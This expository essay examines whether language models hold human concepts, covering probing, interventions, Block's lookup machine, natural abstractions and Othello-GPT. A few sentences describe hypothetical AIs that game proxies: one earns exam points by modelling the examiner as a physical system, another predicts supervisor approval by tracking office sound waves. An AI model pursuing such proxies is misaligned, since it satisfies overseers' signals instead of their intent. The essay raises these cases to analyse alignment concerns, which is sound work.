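# Do large language models have human concepts? What their behaviour can and cannot show

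## The question and the kinds of evidence

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They usually answer questions from school physics, grammar and law correctly, and many users conclude that the models have the concepts used in those subjects, such as force, verb and contract. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that conclusion follows. A correct answer shows that something in the network distinguishes the right continuation from the wrong ones, but the network may be using different distinctions from the ones people use, which happen to give the same answers to the questions tested.

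### A classifier whose labels are tokens

A classifier takes an input and gives each of several labels a score. A spam filter, for instance, scores an email for "spam" and for "not spam". A language model does the same job with far more labels. Its input is the text so far, and its labels are the tokens of a fixed vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the arithmetic in between: each token enters as a list of numbers, and layer after layer of the network recomputes that list in the light of the other tokens. The last layer yields one score per vocabulary item. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary,

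$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

In a simplified example, the text is "Six is an even" and the vocabulary holds only "number", "integer" and "tempo", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

During training, the text that people actually wrote supplies the right label at every position. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over all $N$ positions:

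$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In the example, that position adds 0.41 to the sum if "number" comes next and 2.41 if "tempo" does. For each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. Nobody writes a rule about even numbers into the weights. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to norms such as honesty. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

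The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so two models that work differently inside have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) therefore argues that we can learn little from the training task about how a model fulfils it. This is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a model trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason.

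### Words, concepts and what they apply to

A category is a way of grouping things, such as even number, bird or force. An ontology is the set of categories, and relations between them, that a person, a science or a system uses to describe the world. LessWrong's *Ontology*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, illustrates the idea with two English speakers, Alice and Bob. The word "chairs" picks out very similar sets of possible objects for Alice and Bob, so they can talk easily and each can predict how the other will make sense of a furnished room. The entry adds that an AI system might group the same objects very differently.

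A concept is whatever a thinker or system uses to represent a category, recognise its members and reason about them. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, having a concept requires. Saying that a model has the concept of an even number therefore means that something inside the network represents evenness, and that the network depends on this representation to sort numbers and draw conclusions about them. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model uses the word "even" correctly, for example by applying it to 14 but not to 15.

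People also confuse having a concept with being something the concept applies to. A doctor can have the concept of measles without ever having had measles, and a baby can have measles without having the concept. Nobody confuses the two with evenness, because a language model is not a number, but it is easy to do with belief or sadness. Evidence that a network represents sadness is not, by itself, evidence that the network is sad.

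### Even numbers in base three

Schoolchildren learn that an even number is divisible by two and that it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The prompt for an odd-or-even task in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), a study of models that handle many small items at once, lists both rules. The two rules always agree in decimal notation. A decimal numeral stands for a sum of digits times powers of ten, and every power from ten upwards is even, so the last digit alone determines whether the number is even. However many decimal numerals a test includes, it therefore cannot distinguish a system that groups numbers by divisibility from one that groups numerals by their last digit.

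In base three, the rules can give different answers. The digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the places are worth one, three, nine and so on, so the numeral 11 stands for three plus one, or four. Four is even, but the numeral ends in an odd digit.

| Number | In base three | Divisible by two? | Ends in an even digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | no | yes |
| 4 | 11 | yes | no |
| 5 | 12 | no | yes |
| 6 | 20 | yes | yes |
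| 7 | 21 | no | no |
| 8 | 22 | yes | yes |

The rules disagree about three, four and five, agree about the next three numbers, and keep alternating in threes indefinitely. Over a long run of base-three numerals, a system that goes by the last digit will be right half the time, no better than chance, while a system that goes by divisibility will always be right. To construct a separating test, the tester names the rival categories, works out where their answers differ, and tests the system on those cases.

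A system that grasps evenness may still fail because it cannot read base three, so the tester should first check that it can convert 11 to four. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner stress that performance is defeasible evidence of competence and that failure can mislead just as success can. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) also points out that a sequence such as 911 is a number in some texts and a mere string in others, and a model has to handle both.

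A pass also has limits, because it rules out the last-digit rule but not every other explanation. Since every power of three is odd, a base-three numeral stands for an even number exactly when its digits add up to an even number. For example, the numeral 11 stands for four, and its digits add up to two. A system that applied the last-digit rule in even bases and the digit-sum rule in odd ones would classify every numeral correctly. It might still fail when asked whether seven marbles can make two equal heaps, so the tester also has to ask questions that aren't about numerals.

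Something similar has happened in real networks. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a function whose values are always odd. The function starts from an odd number $n$, replaces it by $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. For example, 7 goes to 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. They trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, and tested each on 100,000 inputs. The models using bases 24 and 32 never produced an even number. In base 27, where no single digit determines parity, a quarter of the outputs were even.

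The errors are more informative than the totals. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as two, four or eight, as if the halving had stopped too soon. In base 26, more than half of the errors followed nearly the same pattern, but the output was also off by a small odd amount, often 1 or 13. It therefore ended in an odd digit, as a right answer would, even though the calculation had gone wrong in the same way. A test that checked only whether the outputs were odd would have given the base-26 model a high score.

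Whether large language models sort numbers by the last digit is a separate question, but it is plausible that they do. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that these models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value.

### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to get because it needs no access to the inside of a system, and the scores can be compared with people's. But a right answer can come from a test item that was in the training data, from a superficial cue, or in principle from a giant table of questions and answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks two kinds of evidence above correct behaviour: information that a researcher can decode from the network's activity, and information that the network has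 been shown to use.

"Information" has a modest sense here. Smoke carries information about fire, in the stock example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats, and a pattern of activity carries information about evenness if one can tell from the pattern whether the number was even. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier with the network's activity as its input. To build one, a researcher runs a few thousand numerals through the network, records the list of activity values $h$ at one chosen layer each time, and attaches the label "even" or "odd". The network's own weights stay as they are. The researcher then fits

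$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

by adjusting $A$ and $b$ to lower a cross-entropy loss, and measures accuracy on numerals left out of the fitting.

High accuracy may mean that the network has worked out parity. It may also mean that the probe has. If the activity merely preserves the digits, a powerful enough probe can do the rest for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this can go. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, and then gave the same kind of probe a meaningless job: every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random, so that only memorising word by word could succeed. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

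$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe, the kind in the formula above, reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the second learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Selectivity can also change which of a model's layers looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but probes on the second layer were more selective.

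Another control keeps the network's design but replaces its trained weights with random ones, so whatever a probe reads from it cannot come from the network's training. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes moved to an untrained network, so the random-tag score measures more than the probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different objection to random tags. A random-tag task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the arbitrary tags are not the only difference between the control and the real task. These problems are reasons to report several controls rather than none.

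Probes sometimes give a clear result. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks trained for a parity task scored between 99.97% and 100%, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. A failed probe shows much less because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, the failure of a linear probe means only that the property is not linearly decodable at the layer probed.

A probe that perfectly sorts decimal numerals into even and odd may be detecting either that the number is even or only that its last digit is. Both properties give every training example the same label, so the probe's accuracy on decimal numerals can't show which one it detects. Distinguishing them requires testing the probe on base-three numerals, where an even number can end in an odd digit (four is written 11).

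A model may also not use information that a probe can decode from it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change its internal activity and watch the output. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. If a probe can read "plural" off the activity, a researcher can erase the information about number, leave the rest as intact as possible, and check the verb. If agreement breaks down, the model was relying on what the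 researcher erased. Lasri and colleagues (2022), whom Millière and Buckner cite, found this breakdown in their experiments.

Activation patching, another form of intervention, works by transplant. The researcher runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" (the clean run) and on "The key to the cabinet" (the corrupted run), then repeats the corrupted run with the activity of one component copied over from the clean one. van Duijn and colleagues give the measure, where each $P$ is the probability of the target word, here "are":

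$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If "are" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the transplant, the effect is 0.75. A value near 1 means that transplanting this component is enough to restore nearly all of the probability lost between the clean sentence and the corrupted one.

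Interventions can also mislead. As the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* states, deleting a single direction in the activity is not a test of necessity. The same information may survive elsewhere, where a probe refitted after the deletion could still find it. Beckmann and Queloz add that an internal unit should be specific as well as sensitive and causally effective. For example, a unit may respond to every even number, and removing it may spoil the answers, but it is a poor candidate for representing evenness if it responds just as strongly to multiples of five.

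Researchers can also check what happens inside a model when it makes a mistake. If it writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can see whether the probe reads "plural" at that moment, then push the activity towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If both happen, this suggests that the model made the mistake because its internal state was wrong about the subject. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not make this a requirement for representation, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a narrow task.

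For evenness, a strong experiment would combine the separating test with the intervention. Researchers would reverse the pattern that marks even numbers in decimal notation while the network processes the base-three numeral 11, then check whether its answer about sharing out that many marbles also changes. Evidence of this quality is rare. In the survey by van Duijn and colleagues, the evidence for nearly every ability is mainly behavioural. The interventions mostly concern small models and narrow tasks, because outside researchers can intervene only on models whose weights they can access. The companies that build the largest models can run such experiments on their own systems, but independent researchers struggle to repeat them.

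## Whether predicting human text requires human concepts

Two older cases suggest that we need an argument before concluding that a language model must think in human concepts to predict human text well. The conclusion is natural, since the people who wrote the text were thinking in terms of numbers, birds, marriages and so on. But in each of the two cases, a machine gives the answers a person would give without sorting things as a person does. A philosopher imagined the first machine, and researchers built the second.

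### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation by searching a list of stored conversations. The number of possible conversations of that length is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a typist can produce only so many in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers answer as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

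This machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence of his own brilliance, since they come from the grandmasters.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He concluded that how the responses are produced also matters, but he allowed that Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He denied that the machine is intelligent specifically because it works by searching a list. Whether something has human concepts is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, since the Martians might be highly intelligent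 and still divide the world into categories that no human uses.

A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block had already answered one obvious example, that the machine can't discuss this morning's news, by pointing out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

To philosophers, GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment of this kind come to life, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it. Arithmetic shows that it can't literally be Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages, is

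$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but too many remain even without the gibberish. If only two continuations made sense at each of the 1,000 positions, there would still be $2^{1{,}000}$ texts, or about $10^{301}$. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation was $10^{1{,}500}$.

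This didn't trouble Block, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. But the size of the table matters a great deal for a question about real systems. A model that responds sensibly to a wide range of long, new prompts must be doing something other than retrieving complete stored answers. *Representation in large language models* illustrates the limit of retrieval with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

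It doesn't follow that the model uses human categories instead. For one thing, it may still memorise a good deal. *Representation in large language models* cites work by Henighan and colleagues (2023) in which networks stored individual training examples in overlapping patterns of activity. Block suggested a smaller version of his machine, which would combine a small set of recorded conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and producing a stock reply.

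A system can also replace a table with a general rule that isn't the human one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that learned modular addition, which people use to work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised. This clearly differs from Block's machine, but there are many general methods of adding, and people use only a few of them.

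### Images that look mislabelled

The second machine is an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as dog and cat. Researchers can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier confidently labels it a cat. They call such an image an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers make this mistake because they rely on faint pixel patterns that do predict the label "cat" in ordinary photographs. People can't make sense of these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues called them non-robust features because a small change to the image can destroy or reverse them.

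They tested this by building a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they adjusted the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same across the whole set with other pairs of classes. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

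If the new network had learned from what people can see, it should have done very badly on ordinary test images. When the researchers chose the false labels at random, it got about 63% of those images right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and a normally trained network scored about 95%.

In a second version, every class got one fixed false label, so all the dogs carried the same wrong name. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that this test is harder because the visible shapes now predict the label too, whereas with random labels only the non-robust features do. A network that relied on shapes would get ordinary dogs wrong every time. The new network still scored about 44%. Someone who saw only its test results would have assumed that it had learned what dogs and cats look like.

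Later work has narrowed the explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and don't use non-robust features. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. This suggests that the patterns depend as much on the task of sorting labelled photographs as on cats. The 2019 experiment is therefore best read as showing that accurate sorting can rest on distinctions people don't make. It doesn't establish how often this happens, and it used image networks that are very small by today's standards.

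A label such as "cat" gives a network very little information. It doesn't indicate that cats have whiskers, chase mice or belong to the same family as lions. The argument that language models share human concepts starts from the fact that they have to predict sentences about all these things.

### The argument from compactness

A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gave probability $p$, so a lower training loss means a shorter encoding. Suppose a collection of text includes a million sentences, each saying whether a different number is even or odd. A model that cannot tell even from odd gives each answer a probability of one half, so the answers take one bit each, or a million bits in total. Storing all the answers in the model would take just as much space. A rule for telling even from odd takes very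 little space and brings the number of bits needed for the answers close to zero. Since a model sees far more text than it can store, training favours learning rules over memorising answers.

The next step in the argument is that a compact model of text must represent what the text is about. What people write about eggs depends partly on facts about eggs, such as that they set when heated, break when dropped and go off if kept too long. A model could learn separate word patterns for recipes, shopping advice and complaints about hotel breakfasts, but it would save space by representing the facts behind all of them. The final step is that people arrived at categories such as "egg" under similar pressure, because these categories support many predictions with little effort. A machine that needs to predict accurately with little computation should end up with much the same categories.

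The first step is simple mathematics. The second is an empirical claim, and the best-known test of it is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game. The last step is the most doubtful. The last-digit rule is enough for the million sentences about numbers. But if the collection also contains base-three numerals, word problems and proofs about sums of odd numbers, a separate trick for each will take more capacity than a single representation of evenness for all of them. The argument is therefore strongest for categories that appear in many different contexts. It is much weaker when the data come from one narrow source. For example, a network may predict planetary orbits very well without the concept of force.

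### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong, has developed the last step into what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from physics. The air in a room consists of an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but the reading on a thermometer across the room depends on almost none of that detail. Collisions scramble it, and what is left over is a handful of quantities such as temperature and pressure. More generally, let $X$ be the detailed state of one part of the world and $Y$ the state of something far away from it. An abstraction of $X$ is a summary $f(X)$, much smaller than $X$ itself, that keeps nearly everything relevant to $Y$:

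$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have small summaries of this kind, that everyday human concepts roughly correspond to them, and that very different minds would learn the same ones. His best guess at the reason is that physics is local, so one thing can affect another only through what lies between them. He expects that universes with quite different laws would produce many of the same high-level categories if their causes were arranged in space and time as ours are.

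Even if small summaries exist, minds may not converge on them. Which summary is adequate depends on what a mind wants to predict. A cook and a chemist, for example, need to know different things about the same pan of sugar. It also depends on how accurate the predictions must be. If a system needs much smaller errors than people make, our categories may be too coarse for it, just as temperature is too coarse for predicting where a particular molecule will go. The hypothesis also seems to suit some categories better than others. Carbon atoms arranged as diamond are a good candidate, while "human" is a worse one because people disagree about where to draw its boundary.

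### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed a related idea that is easier to measure. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows. On this view, a photograph of an apple on a table and the sentence "there is an apple on the table" are like shadows of the same situation.

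To test it, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the ten other items whose internal representations were most similar in the vision network, made the same list for the language model, and counted the overlap. With $n$ items and $k$ neighbours per item,

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

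Two unrelated sets of lists would score about 0.01, because two random lists of ten from the same thousand items share 1% of their items on average. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks more closely. The best scored about 0.16, which is far above chance but means that the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

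Jha and colleagues later tested the idea, in 2025, by training a system to translate one text model's representations into another's without ever showing it the same text encoded by both. The cosine similarity between the translations and the correct representations was as high as 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This could hardly work unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways. However, all the models had learned from human writing, so the similarity could come from the people who wrote the texts rather than from the world.

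Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get larger, even without any real increase in agreement. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Image and text models still agreed to a significant degree about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

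This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis but falls short of showing that networks have human concepts. Two networks may both place a heron next to an egret and a stork even though neither separates birds from everything else. People also photograph and write about the things they find worth noticing, so two networks trained on those photographs and texts might agree because people selected the same things for both.

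### Predicting a process without resembling it

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2023, argues that a system can predict a process well without working anything like it, so a model's success at predicting human text does not show that it thinks like a human. For example, a programmer can often tell what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and carrying them out one at a time, as the computer does.

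The essay then imagines a language model trained only on an alien civilisation's internet. Would this model think more like the aliens, or more like the models humans have trained on human text? The essay leaves the question open, but the answer depends on where categories come from. If they come from the training text, the alien model should resemble the aliens. If they come from the design of the network and the task of predicting tokens, it should resemble our models, and neither kind of model need be much like the writers of its training text. If Wentworth is right that the world supplies them, aliens, humans and both kinds of model should share many categories.

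The essay also asks whether a model trained on both human and alien text could translate between them without having seen any translated sentences. Jha and colleagues took a small step towards an answer by showing that structure alone can be enough to match two models' representations. But those models learned only from text written by humans. Aliens who navigate by smell, or who never die, might write texts whose structure matches ours closely on chemistry but much less closely on cooking or inheritance.

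We can't get an alien internet, so people argue from the evidence available. A reader of the essay responded with a list of more than a dozen papers that compare language models with human brains. Many of them use a model's internal activity to predict activity in brain scans. The essay's author replied that this work concerns the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the essay was about human thinking as a whole. The title of one listed paper raises the question of whether the match between models and brains comes from a shared way of predicting or just from the discovery of useful features.

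People also often cite human-like mistakes as evidence that language models are similar to humans. The essay discusses text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, which was given a record of a Python session that made no sense as written and had to continue it. A distracted person might have made similar guesses. The author attributes such similarities to the model and the distracted person being about equally good at the task, and to some of these tasks having no clear right answer. Another reader instead thought the model was doing what people do when they make a snap judgement.

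That reader also proposed a test in which researchers would invent a process that generates a partly predictable sequence, play it to people as sounds and feed it to a network as tokens. If people were surprised at the same points where the network had given the next token a low probability, the network could not have learned this by imitating human writers, because no human wrote the sequence. The essay covers only predictions of the next token or two, not models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

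The essay is right that prediction doesn't guarantee resemblance, as the Python example proves. But the example also partly supports the opposing view. The programmer and the computer work very differently, but both keep track of the value of each variable. If the program sets `a` to 3 and later prints it, a programmer who loses track of `a` will get the output wrong. So two systems can think differently and still share categories, and the argument from compactness is only about the categories.

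### Electrons, actions and effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made the strongest claim on the other side. In 2022 he wrote that an AI does not think with the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this to existing systems as well as future ones, arguing that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking and that even someone who could see what its billions of numbers represented would very likely find little that translated into human thought.

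In a 2024 comment to Wentworth, he took a more graded position. He expected an AI's ontology to line up noticeably with ours where it served purely to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't have been surprised to find that the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in categories that depend on actions and on what one can do with things. "Chair" may be an example, since people group chairs together largely because people sit on them.

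Yudkowsky expected human and AI concepts to overlap least in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. "Heavy" works a little like this, because a suitcase that is heavy for a child isn't heavy for a crane. His example was "easy to understand". He argued that easiness isn't a property of the environment, and that an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He added that he wouldn't be too surprised if something in the AI matched the human notion.

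Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since a mind with recognisable thoughts about electrons isn't completely alien. The later statement is more useful because it makes different predictions for different concepts, which researchers can test one at a time.

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" for itself as a person does, and thought this too obvious to discuss much. But he suggested, though not confidently, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural category for any system that has to predict humans, even one with a very different mind. If he is right, people could still refer to such concepts when instructing an AI, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about them or apply them to itself.

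This reply has some force for a language model, because its environment consists mostly of human writing. Its training data contains plenty of evidence of what people find easy, even if easiness is not part of the physical world. Textbooks start with what beginners find easy, and students post questions about what they found hard. A model that ignored the difference would predict both kinds of text badly.

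### Using a category and modelling the people who use it

Wentworth's reply depends on the difference between thinking in our categories and modelling people who do. A historian of medicine can predict which patients a medieval physician would have bled, and explain why in terms of the four humours, without thinking of her own illnesses in those terms.

Wentworth had earlier described an extreme case of an AI that works this way. It represents the whole world, including human beings, as quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics, and never reasons in terms of persons, chairs or promises. Given an exam question, it could work out which sounds or marks would cause the examiner, treated as a physical system, to award a point, and then produce them. In 1981, Block had imagined a similar case, a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in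 her body. He held that such a computer would not be doing philosophy.

Wentworth argued that the difference matters even if the answers seem just as good, because "just as good" depends on who is judging. Suppose someone asks the AI to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long thought. The AI has to turn "company" and "accept" into its own terms, and its versions may agree with ours in every case that came up in training but differ in a new one.

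A model may have learned during training to predict a human supervisor's approval by tracking the sound waves in her office. This would work until she left the room. A system that represented her views could then still predict what she would think, but one that had tracked only the sounds would have no good basis for a prediction. Those who think this worry is overdone reply that a person could always stay present, and that training on vast amounts of English would constantly push a system to develop a reliable translation between its own terms and ours.

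No real system could simulate a person particle by particle, which would take impossible amounts of computation, or store Block's table, which would take impossible amounts of memory. Actual language models have far less of both, and using shared categories is one way to predict text within those limits. The extreme cases show that the distinction between predicting human text and having human concepts makes sense, but they don't show whether a given model has those concepts.

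For a text predictor the question has an extra complication, because its training target is what people write, whether or not they are right. Zero is an even number, but some people doubt it. If a fraction $q$ of the relevant sentences state that zero is even and the rest deny it, a model that gives probability $p$ to the correct statement has an expected loss of

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The average prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of human text ($p=q$). If nine in ten writers solve a mathematical problem correctly, the best-scoring prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, even when the mathematics is clear. Accurate prediction therefore requires some model of the writers, including their mistakes. Later training that rewards correct answers can change the answer the model gives when someone asks it directly.

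Nearly everyone who can read a number such as 3,482 can correctly say whether it is even. The simplest way to predict a teacher's answer is therefore to work out whether the number is even. A model of the teacher needs a working method for sorting numbers into even and odd, and it matters less whether we attribute the category to the model or to the teacher it represents. "Easy to understand" is different, because a system could predict exactly where a student will get stuck without ever finding anything difficult itself.

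Researchers could look for this difference by pushing a model's representation of how hard a passage is for a human reader towards "hard". If the model uses this representation only to model its readers, its explanations should become simpler, but the way it works on its own problems should not change. If it also began to check its own work more carefully, or to take more steps before answering, the same representation would be affecting both its explanations and its own problem-solving, which would count against Yudkowsky's prediction for this concept.

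## Board games: positions and players' ideas

According to the argument from compactness, a network trained to predict text will come to represent what the text is about. This is hard to check on ordinary writing, because nobody can list everything a recipe or a hotel complaint is about. It is easier to check on board games, because a list of moves is a kind of text and researchers can compute the exact position it leads to.

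### A network that received only moves

Two people play Othello with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs across the whole board rather than on any simple feature of the previous move.

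In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours, or that discs could change sides. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so predicting them did not require learning good play.

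On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained another copy. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which it could not have achieved by looking up stored games.

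Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. They tried linear probes and probes with a hidden layer, on the trained network and on an untrained copy. The table gives each probe's lowest error across all layers.

| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
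| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The probe with a hidden layer was nearly perfect on the trained network, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that such a probe might have computed the board itself. The result on the untrained network is some evidence against this, because that network's activity also preserves information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. But training might have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use, without the network computing the board.

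The intervention is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Later layers partly restored the original state, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at every later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the adjustment, scored against the same altered boards.

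In a second set of cases, no legal game could produce the altered boards, so the network can't have learned what to do on them by copying games. It made 0.06 errors on average, against 2.59 without the adjustment. The network most likely worked out legal moves from its representation of the board, and so gave the right answers when the researchers changed that representation.

### Mine and yours

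Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's poor results that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation by keeping the same network and changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that a disc belongs to the player about to move. In their measurements, which differ slightly from those of Li and colleagues, a linear probe for black, white or empty got at most 75.0% of squares right. With the new labels, it got 99.6% right.

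The opening of a game shows how the two codings differ. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at E6, which traps the black disc at E5 and turns it white.

| After this move | Player about to move | Disc at C5 | Disc at E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| White plays E6 | Black | black, "mine" | white, "yours" |

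The disc at C5 stays black when White moves, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine" because it is now Black's turn. The disc at E5 changes colour but keeps its label. A disc that is never flipped stays the same colour, but its relative label changes every turn.

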